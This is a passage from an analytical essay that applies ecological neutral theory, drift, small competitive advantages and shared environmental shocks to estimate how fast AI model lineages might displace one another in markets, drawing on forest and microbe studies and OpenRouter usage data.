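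The more independent decisions a market contains, the more closely the models must match. With 42 effective choosers, chance matters about as much as a model's advantage when that advantage is about 2 per cent in growth per renewal period. With a million effective choosers, the advantage would have to be about one part in a million, which is far smaller than any benchmark or survey can detect.

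## Small advantages and the speed of displacement

When one AI lineage is only slightly better than another, the two may share a market for a long time before the better one wins. This is called slow displacement, and it is a form of competitive exclusion. How long it takes depends mainly on the relative growth rate, s, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio of the two lineages' shares changes.

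### The arithmetic of a steady advantage

Suppose that lineage A holds a share p of all use and lineage B holds the rest. If A started with a share p₀ and s stays constant, then after t years

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + s × t.

When the shares start equal, the first term on the right is zero. The ratio reaches 99 to 1 when s × t equals ln(99), so displacement takes ln(99)/s, or about 4.6/s. A challenger that starts with 1 per cent needs twice as long to reach 99 per cent.

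| s per year | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 9.2 years | 18 years |
| 5 | 5 months | 11 months | 22 months |

If B's use grows by 20 per cent in a year, A's grows by 26 per cent when s is 0.05 and by 98 per cent when s is 0.5. When s is 5, A's use would multiply by 178, which seems unlikely unless A is a very small newcomer.

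Overall market growth cancels out because s measures the lineages only relative to each other. Displacement is easy to overlook early on. With a constant s of 0.5, a challenger with 1 per cent of the market would have 11 per cent after five years and 60 per cent after ten.

Extra rivals slow A only a little. If A starts with 20 per cent and four equal rivals hold the rest, it needs 6.0/s to reach 99 per cent, compared with 4.6/s if it starts with 50 per cent against a single rival.

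The same pair of competitors can have very different values of s under different conditions. *Analysis of a mechanistic model of corals in association with multiple symbionts* simulates two types of symbiont living in a coral, one sensitive and one tolerant. Which type wins depends on the amount of light. The losing type could fall from 99 per cent of the symbionts to 1 per cent in as little as 115 days. Near the light level at which the advantage switches, the same fall could take more than 20 years. If s were constant, its value would be about 29 a year in the first case and less than 0.5 a year in the second.

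For AI, the advantage per year depends on the length of the renewal period. If each of A's customers attracts 5 per cent more imitators than each of B's, s is about 0.05 per renewal period. If that period lasts between half a year and seven years, the range estimated earlier, A would take between 46 and 640 years to go from half the market to 99 per cent.

### When chance outweighs the advantage

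These times ignore drift, which can end the competition before a small advantage has much effect. When the shares are nearly equal, an advantage of s raises A's share by about s/4 per renewal period. Drift typically moves it up or down by the square root of 1/(2Jₑ), where Jₑ is the effective number of choosers. With 1,000 effective choosers and an advantage of 0.05, the advantage adds 1.25 percentage points in the first period, while drift typically adds or removes about 2.2.

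The effect of the advantage grows in proportion to time, but the effect of chance grows only in proportion to the square root of time. The two effects become equal after about 8/(Jₑ × s²) periods, which is about three periods with 1,000 choosers and 160 with 20. With 20 choosers, drift alone would usually leave a single lineage long before then, so chance has more influence than the advantage on which lineage survives.

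As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs advantage when Jₑ × s is below one, with s measured per renewal period. The Moran model gives the exact odds. If A starts with i of the J places and each of its members attracts r = 1 + s times as many imitators, its chance of taking over is

(1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−J)).

When A and B start with equal shares, this simplifies to 1/(1 + r^(−J/2)). For 20 choosers and a 5 per cent advantage, 1.05^(−10) is 0.614, so A wins with probability 62 per cent. This formula assumes that a departing individual can be copied; the urn described earlier does not allow that and gives 61 per cent. With 1,000 choosers and the same advantage, B would win about once in 40 billion contests.

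The next table replaces J with the effective number of choosers, which makes it an approximation when some choosers are much larger than others.

| Effective choosers (Jₑ) | A wins with a 0.1% advantage | With a 1% advantage | With a 5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62% |
| 42 | 50.5% | 55% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.3% | Almost always |
| 1,000,000 | Almost always | Almost always | Almost always |

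As Jₑ × s increases, the outcome gradually depends less on chance and more on advantage. When Jₑ × s is 1, the better lineage wins about 62 per cent of contests that start from equal shares. The figure rises to 88 per cent when Jₑ × s is 4 and to more than 99 per cent when it is 10.

Tomoko Ohta, a geneticist who worked with Kimura, made this dependence on population size the basis of her nearly neutral theory in the 1970s. She proposed that many mutations are slightly harmful. Natural selection removes them from large populations, but in small ones chance can spread them as if they were neutral. A difference in growth is near-neutral when it is so small that chance matters about as much as advantage, so whether it is near-neutral depends on the size of the community as well as on the competitors.

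A newcomer that starts with one chooser shows the same effect. If each of its choosers attracts 5 per cent fewer imitators than each of its rival's, it has a 2.9 per cent chance of taking over a market of 20, compared with 5 per cent for an equal newcomer. In a market of 1,000 it has practically no chance. A newcomer whose choosers each attract 5 per cent more imitators would take over the larger market only 4.8 per cent of the time, because most newcomers disappear while they are still small. Starting with 50 choosers instead of one would raise its chance to 91 per cent.

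The time for pure drift is proportional to the number of choosers, while the time for displacement is roughly proportional to the logarithm of that number. With a million independent choosers, drift alone would take the 693,000 renewal periods calculated earlier to remove one of two equal lineages. If one lineage had a 5 per cent advantage, the other would lose its last customer after roughly 240 periods.

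### The ecological dispute over slight differences

Ecologists raised the same objection to Hubbell's model of forests. In 1997, Da-Yong Zhang and Kui Lin modified the model so that species differed slightly in how many offspring they produced or how often they died. Douglas Yu and colleagues published a similar modification in 1998. *Neutral theory in community ecology* (Zhou and Zhang, 2008) reports that both groups found that species coexisted for a much shorter time, and those with more offspring or fewer deaths soon dominated.

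Zhou and Zhang then tested whether a large community or short-distance dispersal could prevent this. In *A Nearly Neutral Model of Biodiversity* (2008), they report that slight differences in fecundity still greatly shortened the time to extinction. Many fewer species remained, and the more fecund ones tended to be more common. They concluded that species in such a community live together "not because of, but in spite of, ecological differences".

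Real tree species differ more than slightly. Among 63 species that Jérôme Chave examined, annual death rates ranged from 0.44 to 16.4 per cent. The ratio of births to deaths ranged from 0.20 to 4.36, and by his statistical test only 26 of the species were neutral. But these rates cover only 1990 to 1995, and a species that does badly for five years may do well later, so the advantages may not be permanent.

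Hubbell replied to the simulations that trees rarely get to use their advantages. Seeds usually land near the parent (dispersal limitation), and most species produce too few to reach every gap in the forest (recruitment limitation). The best competitor for a gap may have no seed there, so a weaker one can fill it. On Barro Colorado, two trees of the same species have on average only four tree species in common among their 20 nearest neighbours, so the same species rarely compete repeatedly. Hubbell argued that exclusion would therefore be slow enough for new species to make up for the losses.

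He based much of this on a 1995 model by George Hurtt and Stephen Pacala, who called such victories "winning by forfeit". But the species in that model also had different niches. When Tang and Zhou removed the niches in 2011, recruitment limitation was no longer enough to prevent fairly rapid exclusion, as Peng, Zhou and Zhang note in *Dispersal and recruitment limitation contribute differently to community assembly* (2012).

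Peng and colleagues separated the two kinds of limitation in a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells, each with room for one adult tree. Each tree had a 5 per cent chance of dying in each time step. Seeds competed for the empty cells, and each species' competitive ability was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of one. The standard deviation was 0 in the neutral case and 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05 in the others. Each tree produced 1, 10 or 100 seeds per step, and dispersal ranged from extremely short to almost unrestricted. Peng and colleagues ran each combination 100 times for 10,000 steps, or about 500 renewal periods, without adding new species.

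When trees produced plenty of seeds that travelled far, diversity fell slowly in the neutral forest and very quickly in all the other forests, even with a standard deviation of 0.005. Moderate limits on seed number and dispersal made almost no difference. At the smallest standard deviation, restricting each tree to one seed per step preserved diversity well, even when seeds could travel anywhere. Extremely short dispersal did not preserve diversity well unless seeds were also scarce.

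The number of seeds that reach a gap explains much of this result. If k seeds from randomly chosen trees compete for a gap, a small advantage has (k − 1)/k of its full effect, because some of the seeds will belong to the same species. With one seed there is no competition and the advantage has no effect. With two it has half its effect, and with ten it has 90 per cent. If seeds land at random and each tree produces one, 58 per cent of the gaps that receive any seeds receive only one. Averaged over all these gaps, an advantage has about 23 per cent of its full effect, so exclusion takes about four times as long. With ten seeds per tree, the advantage keeps 89 per cent of its effect and exclusion is only slightly slower. (These percentages are a new calculation that ignores distance, and do not come from Peng and colleagues.)

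Hubbell was therefore right that a shortage of seeds can delay exclusion, but in these simulations only an extreme shortage delayed it much. Peng and colleagues also found that a neutral-looking pattern of common and rare species could hide a lasting advantage. When a severe shortage produced such a pattern, the better competitors among the common species still tended to be more abundant.

### Trade-offs and individual variation

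Another defence of neutral theory is that species can differ without any of them having an advantage. Lin, Zhang and He (2009), in *Demographic trade-offs in a neutral model explain death-rate–abundance-rank relationship*, point out that the critical simulations of 1997 and 1998 changed either birth rates or death rates while holding the other fixed. If members of one species die at twice the rate of another but also reproduce twice as fast, they produce the same number of offspring over their lifetimes, on average.

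Lin and colleagues simulated two such species in a community of 500 individuals, with 1,000 runs for each combination of rates. Each species' chance of taking over equalled its starting share, as in the ordinary neutral model, but the time until one disappeared varied more than tenfold. Species that started in equal numbers coexisted longest when they differed most in their birth and death rates. If one started out rare, they coexisted longest when the rare species had the lower death rate, because its numbers then changed little from year to year and it was less likely to disappear by chance.

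Lin and colleagues also simulated a community of 200,000 individuals in which new species kept arriving with random death rates and matching birth rates. Long-lived newcomers were more likely to survive while rare, but species with higher death rates were more likely to become very abundant once established. Common species had similarly shown higher death rates in seven tropical forest plots. Other ecologists had taken this as evidence against neutral theory, but the simulation showed that a neutral model with trade-offs could also produce it.

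This defence works only if the trade-off is almost exact, which Purves and Turnbull considered very unlikely. In the same model, a species with a higher ratio of births to deaths than the other eventually excludes it.

Beckage, Gross and colleagues (2012), in *Individual variation and weak neutrality as determinants of forest diversity*, offer a less demanding defence. They argue that trees within a species differ so much that species with different averages still overlap broadly. For example, suppose that seedlings of species A are one point better on average than those of species B, and that the difference in quality between a random seedling of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. The A seedling would win 54 per cent of contests, so the outcome at any one gap is nearly random.

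Over 1,000 such gaps, A would win a majority more than 99 per cent of the time. Beckage and colleagues acknowledge that the small advantage slows exclusion but does not prevent it, and they rely on changing conditions to reverse the advantage before either species disappears. They also cite simulations by Jeremy Lichstein and colleagues in which individual variation had only a weak effect on coexistence. In those simulations, the better species became almost certain to take each site as the number of seeds rose.

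### Similar competitors in the laboratory

Violle, Nemergut and colleagues (2011), in *Phylogenetic limiting similarity and competitive exclusion*, found that similar species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, lasted together for less time than dissimilar ones. The opposite might be expected if small advantages produce slow exclusion. The researchers put every possible pair of ten species into bottles of nutrient liquid, with three bottles for each of the 45 pairs and about 100 individuals of each species in a bottle. All the bottles contained the same three kinds of bacteria as food.

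Violle and colleagues took weekly samples and counted a species as extinct if it went undetected for three consecutive weeks. One species excluded the other in 72 of the 135 bottles, although every species survived when it was alone. Exclusion was more frequent and faster between close relatives. Even when both species survived, the weaker one's population fell further below its normal size if its competitor was a close relative. Species with similar mouth sizes also excluded each other more often, probably because they ate similar bacteria.

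This is consistent with the arithmetic of small advantages, because relatives can depend on the same food without being equally good at getting it. Violle and colleagues measured relatedness and mouth size, but not competitive ability. The experiment was also too short to detect slow displacement. A species that falls from half the population to 1 per cent in eight weeks has a disadvantage of about 0.57 a week. A disadvantage of 0.05 a week would take 92 weeks to cause the same fall, but monitoring ended after ten weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared food makes exclusion more likely, but weak evidence about what happens between species that are almost equally good at getting that food.

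Experiments with more closely matched competitors have given mixed results. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation in the light spectrum* describes a study by Hansen and Hubbell of two bacteria that needed similar minimum amounts of tryptophan, the nutrient in shortest supply. The two coexisted, as neutral theory predicts.

The same paper reports a test with two species of microscopic phytoplankton, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, which needed nearly equal minimum amounts of phosphorus. Their shares moved smoothly towards the same stable mix from very different starting points, because the species used different parts of the light spectrum. Had they competed only for phosphorus, their shares should have drifted. Two competitors that match on the measured resource can therefore coexist because they differ in some other way.

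### Measuring coexistence by exclusion rate

*Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence* (Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues, 2017) separates the two kinds of similarity that the ciliate experiment combined. Niche overlap is how much competitors depend on the same resources, and competitive similarity is how close they are in their ability to obtain them. The paper proposes measuring coexistence by the exclusion rate, which is one divided by the expected time until one competitor disappears. Stable coexistence has a rate of zero when chance plays no role, and slow displacement has a rate slightly above zero.

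They calculate competitive similarity and niche overlap from how fast each species consumes two resources. For example, if species A consumes the resources at rates of 3 and 2, and species B at 2 and 2.5, multiplying each species' rates gives competitive abilities of 6 and 5. Their competitive similarity is then 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing each species' first rate by its second gives preferences of 1.5 and 0.8, so their niche overlap is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53.

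In their simplified model, a rare species can grow if its consumption rates, each divided by the common species' rate for the same resource, average more than one. For B, the average is (2/3 + 2.5/2)/2, or 0.96. Once A is common, B therefore shrinks by about 4 per cent per average lifetime and will slowly disappear. If B consumed the resources at rates of 1.5 and 3.5 instead, each species could grow when rare, so both would persist. B's overall ability would hardly have changed, but its resource use would overlap less with A's.

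Carmel and colleagues found that exclusion is faster when species' niches overlap more and slower when their competitive abilities are more similar. If species with similar niches also tend to have similar abilities, exclusion can be fastest between moderately similar species, because very different species hardly compete and very similar ones compete strongly but almost evenly. This might explain both the ciliates and neutral theory, although Carmel and colleagues note that the result depends on how niche overlap and competitive ability are related in nature, which few studies have measured.

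With random births and deaths added to the model, exclusion became faster as populations shrank from about 2,000 to 200 and then 20. In the smallest populations, even pairs that should have coexisted permanently were at risk of exclusion, and only those with little niche overlap tended to last. Similarly, a market with few effective choosers could lose a lineage by chance even if each lineage had its own kind of customer.

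Exclusion rate is more useful for AI than a simple prediction that one lineage will eventually win, because it can be used to estimate whether lineages will share power for a few years or a century. But the estimate is only as reliable as the growth rates used to calculate it. Two frontier models that compete for the same customers have high niche overlap, so a small error in estimating their relative growth could change the expected time to exclusion by decades.

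### Contracts, integration costs and scarce computing capacity

Hubbell's delaying factors have rough counterparts in AI markets. Some postpone customers' choices, and others make those choices depend less on which model is better. No published study appears to have measured how these factors affect displacement between AI lineages, so the examples here are invented and the calculations are new.

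Long contracts mainly postpone choices. If customers switch from one-year to two-year contracts, the time between renewals doubles, and so does the time to displacement. A's advantage at each renewal stays the same, and drift slows by the same factor as displacement, so A's chance of winning does not change.

A shortage of computing capacity can reduce the advantage itself. Suppose half of all customers making a choice find only one developer with spare capacity, and the chance that they find a given developer equals its existing share. Those customers cannot act on a preference for A, so A's average advantage falls by half. This is the closest parallel to winning by forfeit in a forest. Displacement again takes twice as long, but chance now has more influence on who wins.

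| Conditions | Advantage per renewal period | Renewal period | Time from 50% to 99% in a large market | A's chance of winning with 42 effective choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice every year | 5% | 1 year | 92 years | 74% |
| Two-year contracts | 5% | 2 years | 184 years | 74% |
| Capacity shortage | 2.5% | 1 year | 184 years | 63% |

A shortage would have a different effect if only A's developer ran out of capacity. A's use could then grow no faster than its developer's supply of servers, however many customers preferred it, and the remaining customers would use B. If B's use grew faster than A's capacity, B would gain share despite being the weaker model, but only until A's developer obtained more servers.

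Integration costs, the costs of adapting software and staff to another model, can delay displacement and then make it sudden. Suppose switching to A would save B's customers 5 per cent of their yearly spending but carry a one-time cost of 10 per cent. A customer who plans only one year ahead would stay, so A's advantage would have no effect on that customer's choice. A customer who plans three years ahead would expect to save 15 per cent of a year's spending and should move. If A's saving later grows to 12 per cent a year, even customers who plan one year ahead have a reason to leave, and B could lose many of them at once. A long period of stable shares could therefore end much more suddenly than a constant s would suggest.

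New customers have nothing to move, so A's advantage still affects their choice. If the market grows by 50 per cent a year, existing customers never switch, and A attracts new customers at 1.05 times B's rate per existing customer, A would need about 280 years to go from half the market to 99 per cent. It would need about 94 years if existing customers also chose again every year. JPMorgan's portal gives the bank access to several outside suppliers, which presumably makes switching easier and the bank's choices more sensitive to small differences.

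Displacement may be slow because customers rarely choose a model or because model A's advantage is small, and total market shares do not show which. The choices of customers whose contracts have just ended help distinguish the two. If they pick A more often than its existing share would predict, A has an advantage whose effect long contracts are delaying. Integration costs may still keep some of them with their current model, so comparing them with new customers would show how much of A's advantage those costs suppress.

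## Model releases as shocks that move whole lineages

A new model can make a whole lineage more attractive within weeks, and a rival's release can reverse that a few months later. Neither drift nor a steady advantage describes such changes well, because drift is the sum of many independent choices and a steady advantage always favours the same lineage. Ecologists had to add shifts like these to neutral theory because the forests in their models changed too slowly under drift alone.

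### Why drift alone is too slow

In the pure neutral model, a common species takes about as many generations to reach its present abundance as it has members, and about as many again to disappear. Kessler, Suweis and colleagues (2015), in *Neutral dynamics with environmental noise*, applied this rule to a common Amazonian tree with a billion individuals. At 50 years per generation, its rise from a single founder would have taken 50 billion years, which is more than the age of the universe. Fossils suggest that species typically last a few million years. Robert Ricklefs had reached the same conclusion about songbirds and their relatives, writing that "drift is simply too slow to account for the rate of turnover". (Newcomers with a single member have the opposite problem, since the model removes most of them too quickly.)

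Species' abundances also swing more widely than drift predicts. Kessler and colleagues examined counts of trees on Barro Colorado, fish caught on the filter screens of a British power station, and prairie plants in Kansas. In all three, the variance of the logarithm of a species' growth increased roughly in proportion to the time between counts. That pattern would arise if good and bad periods multiplied a whole species' numbers by random factors.

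A random event that helps or harms all members of a lineage at once is a shared shock, which ecologists call environmental stochasticity. A drought, for example, can harm every tree of a species that needs wet soil. Shared shocks change a lineage in proportion to its size, whereas luck that affects each member independently changes it in proportion to the square root of its size. If a small lineage in a large market has 100 customers, independent luck typically adds or removes about 14 in one renewal period, and a 10 per cent shock adds or removes 10. If the lineage has a million customers, independent luck typically adds or removes about 1,400, and the same shock adds or removes 100,000.

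Shared shocks need not favour any lineage in the long run. Under time-averaged neutrality, some lineages do better than others at any given moment, but all have the same average growth over time. Growth must be averaged on a logarithmic scale for two rivals to be even. A lineage that halves must double to return to its original size, and if it grows by only 50 per cent, it is still a quarter smaller than when it started.

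Kessler and colleagues estimated that, with shocks as strong as those on Barro Colorado, the Amazonian tree could have reached a billion individuals in 50,000 to 150,000 years, depending on how the good and bad periods balance. They extrapolated from only 15 years of tree counts and warned that the shocks could actually be much stronger or weaker. Even with a tenfold error, the species would be young enough to be plausible.

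### Why size stops giving protection

Danino, Kessler and Shnerb (2016), in *Stability of two-species communities*, calculated how long two equal rivals last when drift and shared shocks act together. The model has three parameters. N is the number of places, γ (gamma) is the relative growth rate of whichever rival is currently favoured, and δ (delta) is the average number of renewal periods before the favour passes to the other. The ratio of shared shocks to drift is then

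G = N × δ × γ² / 2.

If G is far below one, drift dominates and the rivals last 0.69 N periods on average, as in the ordinary neutral model. If G is far above one, they last about

((ln G)² + π²/3) / (δ × γ²)

periods. N now matters only through the logarithm of G. The next table applies their full formula to rivals that start equal, with a γ of 0.2 and a δ of 1, so that the favoured lineage gains on the other by about 20 per cent per renewal period and stays in favour for one period on average.

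| Places (N) | G | Renewal periods with drift alone | Renewal periods with shared shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 693 | 289 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 693,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20 million | 693 million | 7,100 |

Shared shocks make the most difference in large markets, which seemed safe for centuries under drift alone. They shorten the contest by a factor of more than 250 in a market of a million choosers, but hardly matter among 20 independent choosers, because drift there is already fast.

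A simpler calculation gives these times in years. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio of two lineages' shares moves up and down at random, with a volatility of σ (sigma) per square-root year. After t years, its typical distance from the start is σ × √t, so its average squared distance is σ² × t. As before, a split of 99 to 1 corresponds to a distance of ln(99). From equal shares, the average time until either lineage is that far ahead is therefore

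ln(99)² / σ², or about 21/σ² years.

| σ | Typical split one year after equality | Average time to 99 to 1 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 to 38 | 84 years |
| 1 | 73 to 27 | 21 years |
| 2 | 88 to 12 | 5 years |

This formula does not depend on the number of customers, so a market with a billion customers would become as lopsided as one with a few thousand, and just as quickly. Removing a lineage's last customer takes longer in a larger market, but increasing the market from a thousand customers to a million only quadruples that time. Under drift, the same increase would make it take a thousand times as long.

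Shared shocks also weaken the link between a lineage's share and its chance of winning. If only drift acts, a lineage with 10 per cent of the market and a single rival has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent before it falls to 1 per cent. The chance is 26 per cent if only shared shocks act, because 10 per cent is about halfway from 1 to 50 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

New entrants benefit even more. Danino and Shnerb (2017) derived the chance that a newcomer with a single member eventually takes over in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*. In a community of a million, that chance is one in a million under drift alone. With the shocks assumed in the first table, their formula gives about one in a thousand, because a run of favorable shocks multiplies the newcomer's numbers and lets it grow from one member to a million in relatively few steps.

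### When shocks protect the rarer lineage

Some shared shocks help rivals coexist. Danino and colleagues illustrate this with ten trees, eight red and two green, where the currently favoured colour always wins a vacant site and each colour is favoured half the time. Green gains a tree if a red one dies while green is favoured, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Red is favoured just as often, but most of the sites it wins were already red. It gains a tree only if a green one dies while red is favoured, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

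Ecologists call this the storage effect. It does not occur if members of the two species meet at random and fight, with the winner replacing the loser. Green and red then meet equally often whichever is favoured, so each has the same chance of gaining a member when it is the favoured one. *Theory of time-averaged neutral dynamics with environmental stochasticity* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) shows that the two arrangements behave identically under drift alone and differ once shared shocks are added.

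A market with fixed contracts resembles the trees. Suppose contracts lapse at random and customers then choose freely, each lineage is in favour half the time, and γ is 0.2. A very small lineage grows by about 22 per cent per renewal period when in favour and shrinks by about 18 per cent when not, an average gain of 2 per cent. By the formula of Danino and colleagues, this gain could outweigh a lasting disadvantage of less than 2 per cent.

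The protection is strongest when favour shifts quickly between lineages. In large communities, the rivals' survival time grows in proportion to N^(1/δ), where N is the number of places and δ is the average time favour lasts, measured in renewal periods. If favour lasts half a renewal period, doubling the number of places quadruples the survival time. If it lasts two periods, doubling the number of places adds only about 40 per cent. Customers who cancel as soon as a rival releases something better are more like the fighting individuals, because a lineage out of favour then loses customers it would otherwise have kept until their contracts ended. The effect also tends to weaken as the number of competitors grows. For AI, it is therefore most plausible where two or three developers compete for customers on annual contracts and the lead changes several times a year.

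### Why a lineage that falls behind can stay behind

Without this protection, shared shocks tend to keep rare lineages rare. Suppose σ is 1 and a lineage has a typical good year. If it started with half the market, it rises to 73 per cent, but if it started with 1 per cent, it rises only to 2.7 per cent. The shock multiplies the ratio of its share to its rival's by the same amount in both cases. Ecologists call this slow movement at low numbers stickiness.

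A lineage with 1 per cent of the market and a σ of 1 would have about a 15 per cent chance of drawing level with a single rival within ten years. With the same σ and 10 per cent of the market, the chance would be 49 per cent. With a σ of 2, even the lineage with 1 per cent would have a 47 per cent chance. High volatility thus shortens the period in which two rivals are comparable, but makes the one that falls behind more likely to catch up.

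These chances assume that the lineage survives while it waits, which high fixed costs may prevent. If a developer with 10 per cent of the market has to close when its share falls to 5 per cent, it has a 25 per cent chance of catching up first. If it can stay open until its share falls to 1 per cent, its chance is 52 per cent. A rich parent company could therefore help a lineage to recover without improving its models.

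Investors seem to have made a similar distinction in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend on selling their models, fell by 35 and 17 per cent respectively. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have other large businesses, lost about 1 per cent, and Xiaomi gained nearly 4 per cent. Other news also moved share prices on those days, including a fall in semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so it is unclear how much of these losses the release caused. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, so the losses do not show how many customers left.

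### Dominance by a few or near-equality

In *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities*, Kessler and Shnerb studied how stickiness affects a community with many species. In their model, all species have the same average growth rate, each receives its own random shocks, and new individuals of every species arrive from outside at the same steady rate. Without these arrivals, one species eventually makes up almost the whole community, and the abundance of every other species falls below any given level. The arrivals keep rare species above a minimum abundance from which they can recover.

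The measure of equality here is the smallest number of species that together make up half of the community. When shocks are weak or arrivals frequent, this number grows in proportion to the total number of species. In one set of simulations it was about 8 per cent of the total, so in a community of 1,000 species, the 80 or so most common would make up half. When shocks are strong or arrivals rare, a few species dominate. In simulations with shocks about five times as strong, doubling the total number of species raised the number needed to make up half by only about 23 per cent.

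The change between these states is abrupt in a very diverse community. Kessler and Shnerb describe it with an exponent, β (beta). Well above the floor, the probability that a species has abundance n is proportional to n^(−β), so a higher β makes very common species rarer. When β is above 2, they are so rare that no small group of species can hold half of the community. Kessler and Shnerb estimated β at 1.3 for bacteria in a human gut, 1.7 for microbes in the ocean, about 2.05 for the world's birds and 2.4 for Amazonian trees. A few types therefore dominate among the microbes but not among the trees, and the birds are close to the boundary.

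Kessler and Shnerb note that competition can produce a similar pattern of common and rare species without outside shocks, so the pattern does not prove that shocks caused it. This can happen if each species does well against some rivals and badly against others in a way that keeps abundances changing chaotically. A small, changing group of species then dominates instead of a single one.

The steady arrivals correspond to customers who try a lineage however small it is, such as companies that test every major model or governments that insist on a domestic supplier. Where such customers are common and shocks are mild, a developer that has fallen behind would have many rivals of similar size and none that is much larger. Where they are rare and shocks are large, it would probably face one or two much larger lineages and remain small for a long time before any recovery. A modest drop in the number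 of customers willing to try small suppliers could therefore lead to consolidation, even if no model became better or worse. With only eight or ten developers at the AI frontier, however, the shift towards dominance would be gradual, because an abrupt change requires far more competitors.

### How model releases change use

Releases act as shared shocks only if they shift usage between lineages. The best early evidence, from Fradkin, covers three releases in early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. He collected daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April and compared usage of similar models before and after each release. In all three cases, usage of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

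The releases differed in whether they displaced existing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not visibly change. Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than comparable models, whose own use did not fall at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users without an obvious loss elsewhere, although it was free and Google limited each developer's use.

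The Gemini releases were shocks to their lineage's share, unlike the replacement of Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7. No rival visibly lost use after the Gemini releases, but rivals can lose share without losing use. If a lineage with 20 units of use in a market of 100 gains 20 new units, its share rises from 20 to 33 per cent and its rivals' combined share falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Fradkin could not rule out other causes of Gemini's growth, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week, and his data leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly.

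Newer data confirm that the ranking of models changes much faster than the ranking of developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records of individual accounts from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 380 trillion tokens. Near the end of that period, 35 per cent of the ten most used models, measured by tokens, were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85 per cent of the top ten developers. Most of the turnover that a new release causes on OpenRouter therefore takes place within lineages or further down the ranking.

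Even a successful release does not remove older versions at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 study of open-weight models, found old and new versions in use side by side. It suggests that customers may be slow to change software they have already adapted to a model, but adds that only usage data from before and after each release could establish this.

Price cuts appear to be weaker shocks than new capabilities. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Cheaper models are often worse, though, which could hide the effect of price. Borri and colleagues compared companies selling the same open-weight model on the same day and found no clear effect of price on use. At least over short periods, both results count against Bertrand's prediction that the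 cheapest seller of identical goods attracts every customer.

### From releases to volatility

No published work seems to estimate σ for AI lineages, but the frequency of releases indicates roughly how much each release would have to shift shares to produce a given σ. Borri and colleagues list 29 major releases by five developers over about two years to March 2026, or roughly three a year per developer, so two rivals would together make about six a year. If each release randomly multiplied or divided the ratio of their shares by 1.2, σ would be about 0.45, and moving from equal shares to a 99-to-1 split would take 106 years on average. With a factor of 1.5 it would take 21 years, and with a factor of two, about 7.

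Actual releases are less random than this, because a new model usually helps the developer that released it. If two developers alternate, their gains largely cancel, and only the differences between good and mediocre releases accumulate. For example, suppose each release raises its developer's use relative to the rival's by either 20 or 80 per cent, with equal probability. The average gain is close to 50 per cent, but the split between the two takes 86 years to reach 99 to 1, instead of 21. Two developers can therefore compete for a long time despite large swings after each release, provided that the one that loses ground can respond with a release of its own.

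*The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports that American companies responded to Kimi K3 with rapid releases of their own. It also reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Limited capacity restricts how large a shock can be, and it would dampen a lineage's best periods more than its worst ones, because a developer can run out of servers when demand rises but not when it falls.

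### Alternating luck and lasting trends

A lineage can gain share for years because it had several good releases in a row or because its developer is better at making them. In the model of Danino and Shnerb, the relative growth rate has a constant part, s₀, and a part that alternates between positive and negative. The alternating part has a strength of g = δγ²/2, which is 0.02 for the shocks in the first table. They calculated how many members a lineage needs before its lasting advantage reliably outweighs chance:

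(e^(g/s₀) − 1) / g.

Without shared shocks, the answer is 1/s₀. A lineage with a lasting advantage of 1 per cent per renewal period would need 100 members without shocks and about 320 with them. With an advantage of 0.2 per cent, it would need 500 and 1.1 million respectively. Chance can therefore decide which lineage wins even in a very large market if advantages alternate strongly and the lasting difference is small.

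A lasting advantage of s per year has as large an effect as the shocks after σ²/s² years. If σ is 1, this takes 400 years for an advantage of 0.05 a year and four years for one of 0.5. The next table combines the two effects for lineages that start with equal shares. Its figures are new calculations that ignore drift and the storage effect.

| σ | Average time to 99 to 1, s = 0.05 | Better lineage wins | Average time to 99 to 1, s = 0.5 | Better lineage wins |
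|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 years | 86% | 9.2 years | Almost always |
| 1 | 21 years | 61% | 9.0 years | 99% |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 53% | 4.8 years | 76% |

When one lineage is slightly better and shocks are large, the market concentrates within a few years, and the better lineage is barely more likely to win than the other.

A lucky release can also give a developer a lasting advantage, because the extra revenue can fund the next release and raise its chance of success. This feedback would violate the assumption of time-averaged neutrality. Early shocks may then decide the outcome, as the first draws do in Hoppe's urn, and the resulting advantage is real even though it began by chance.

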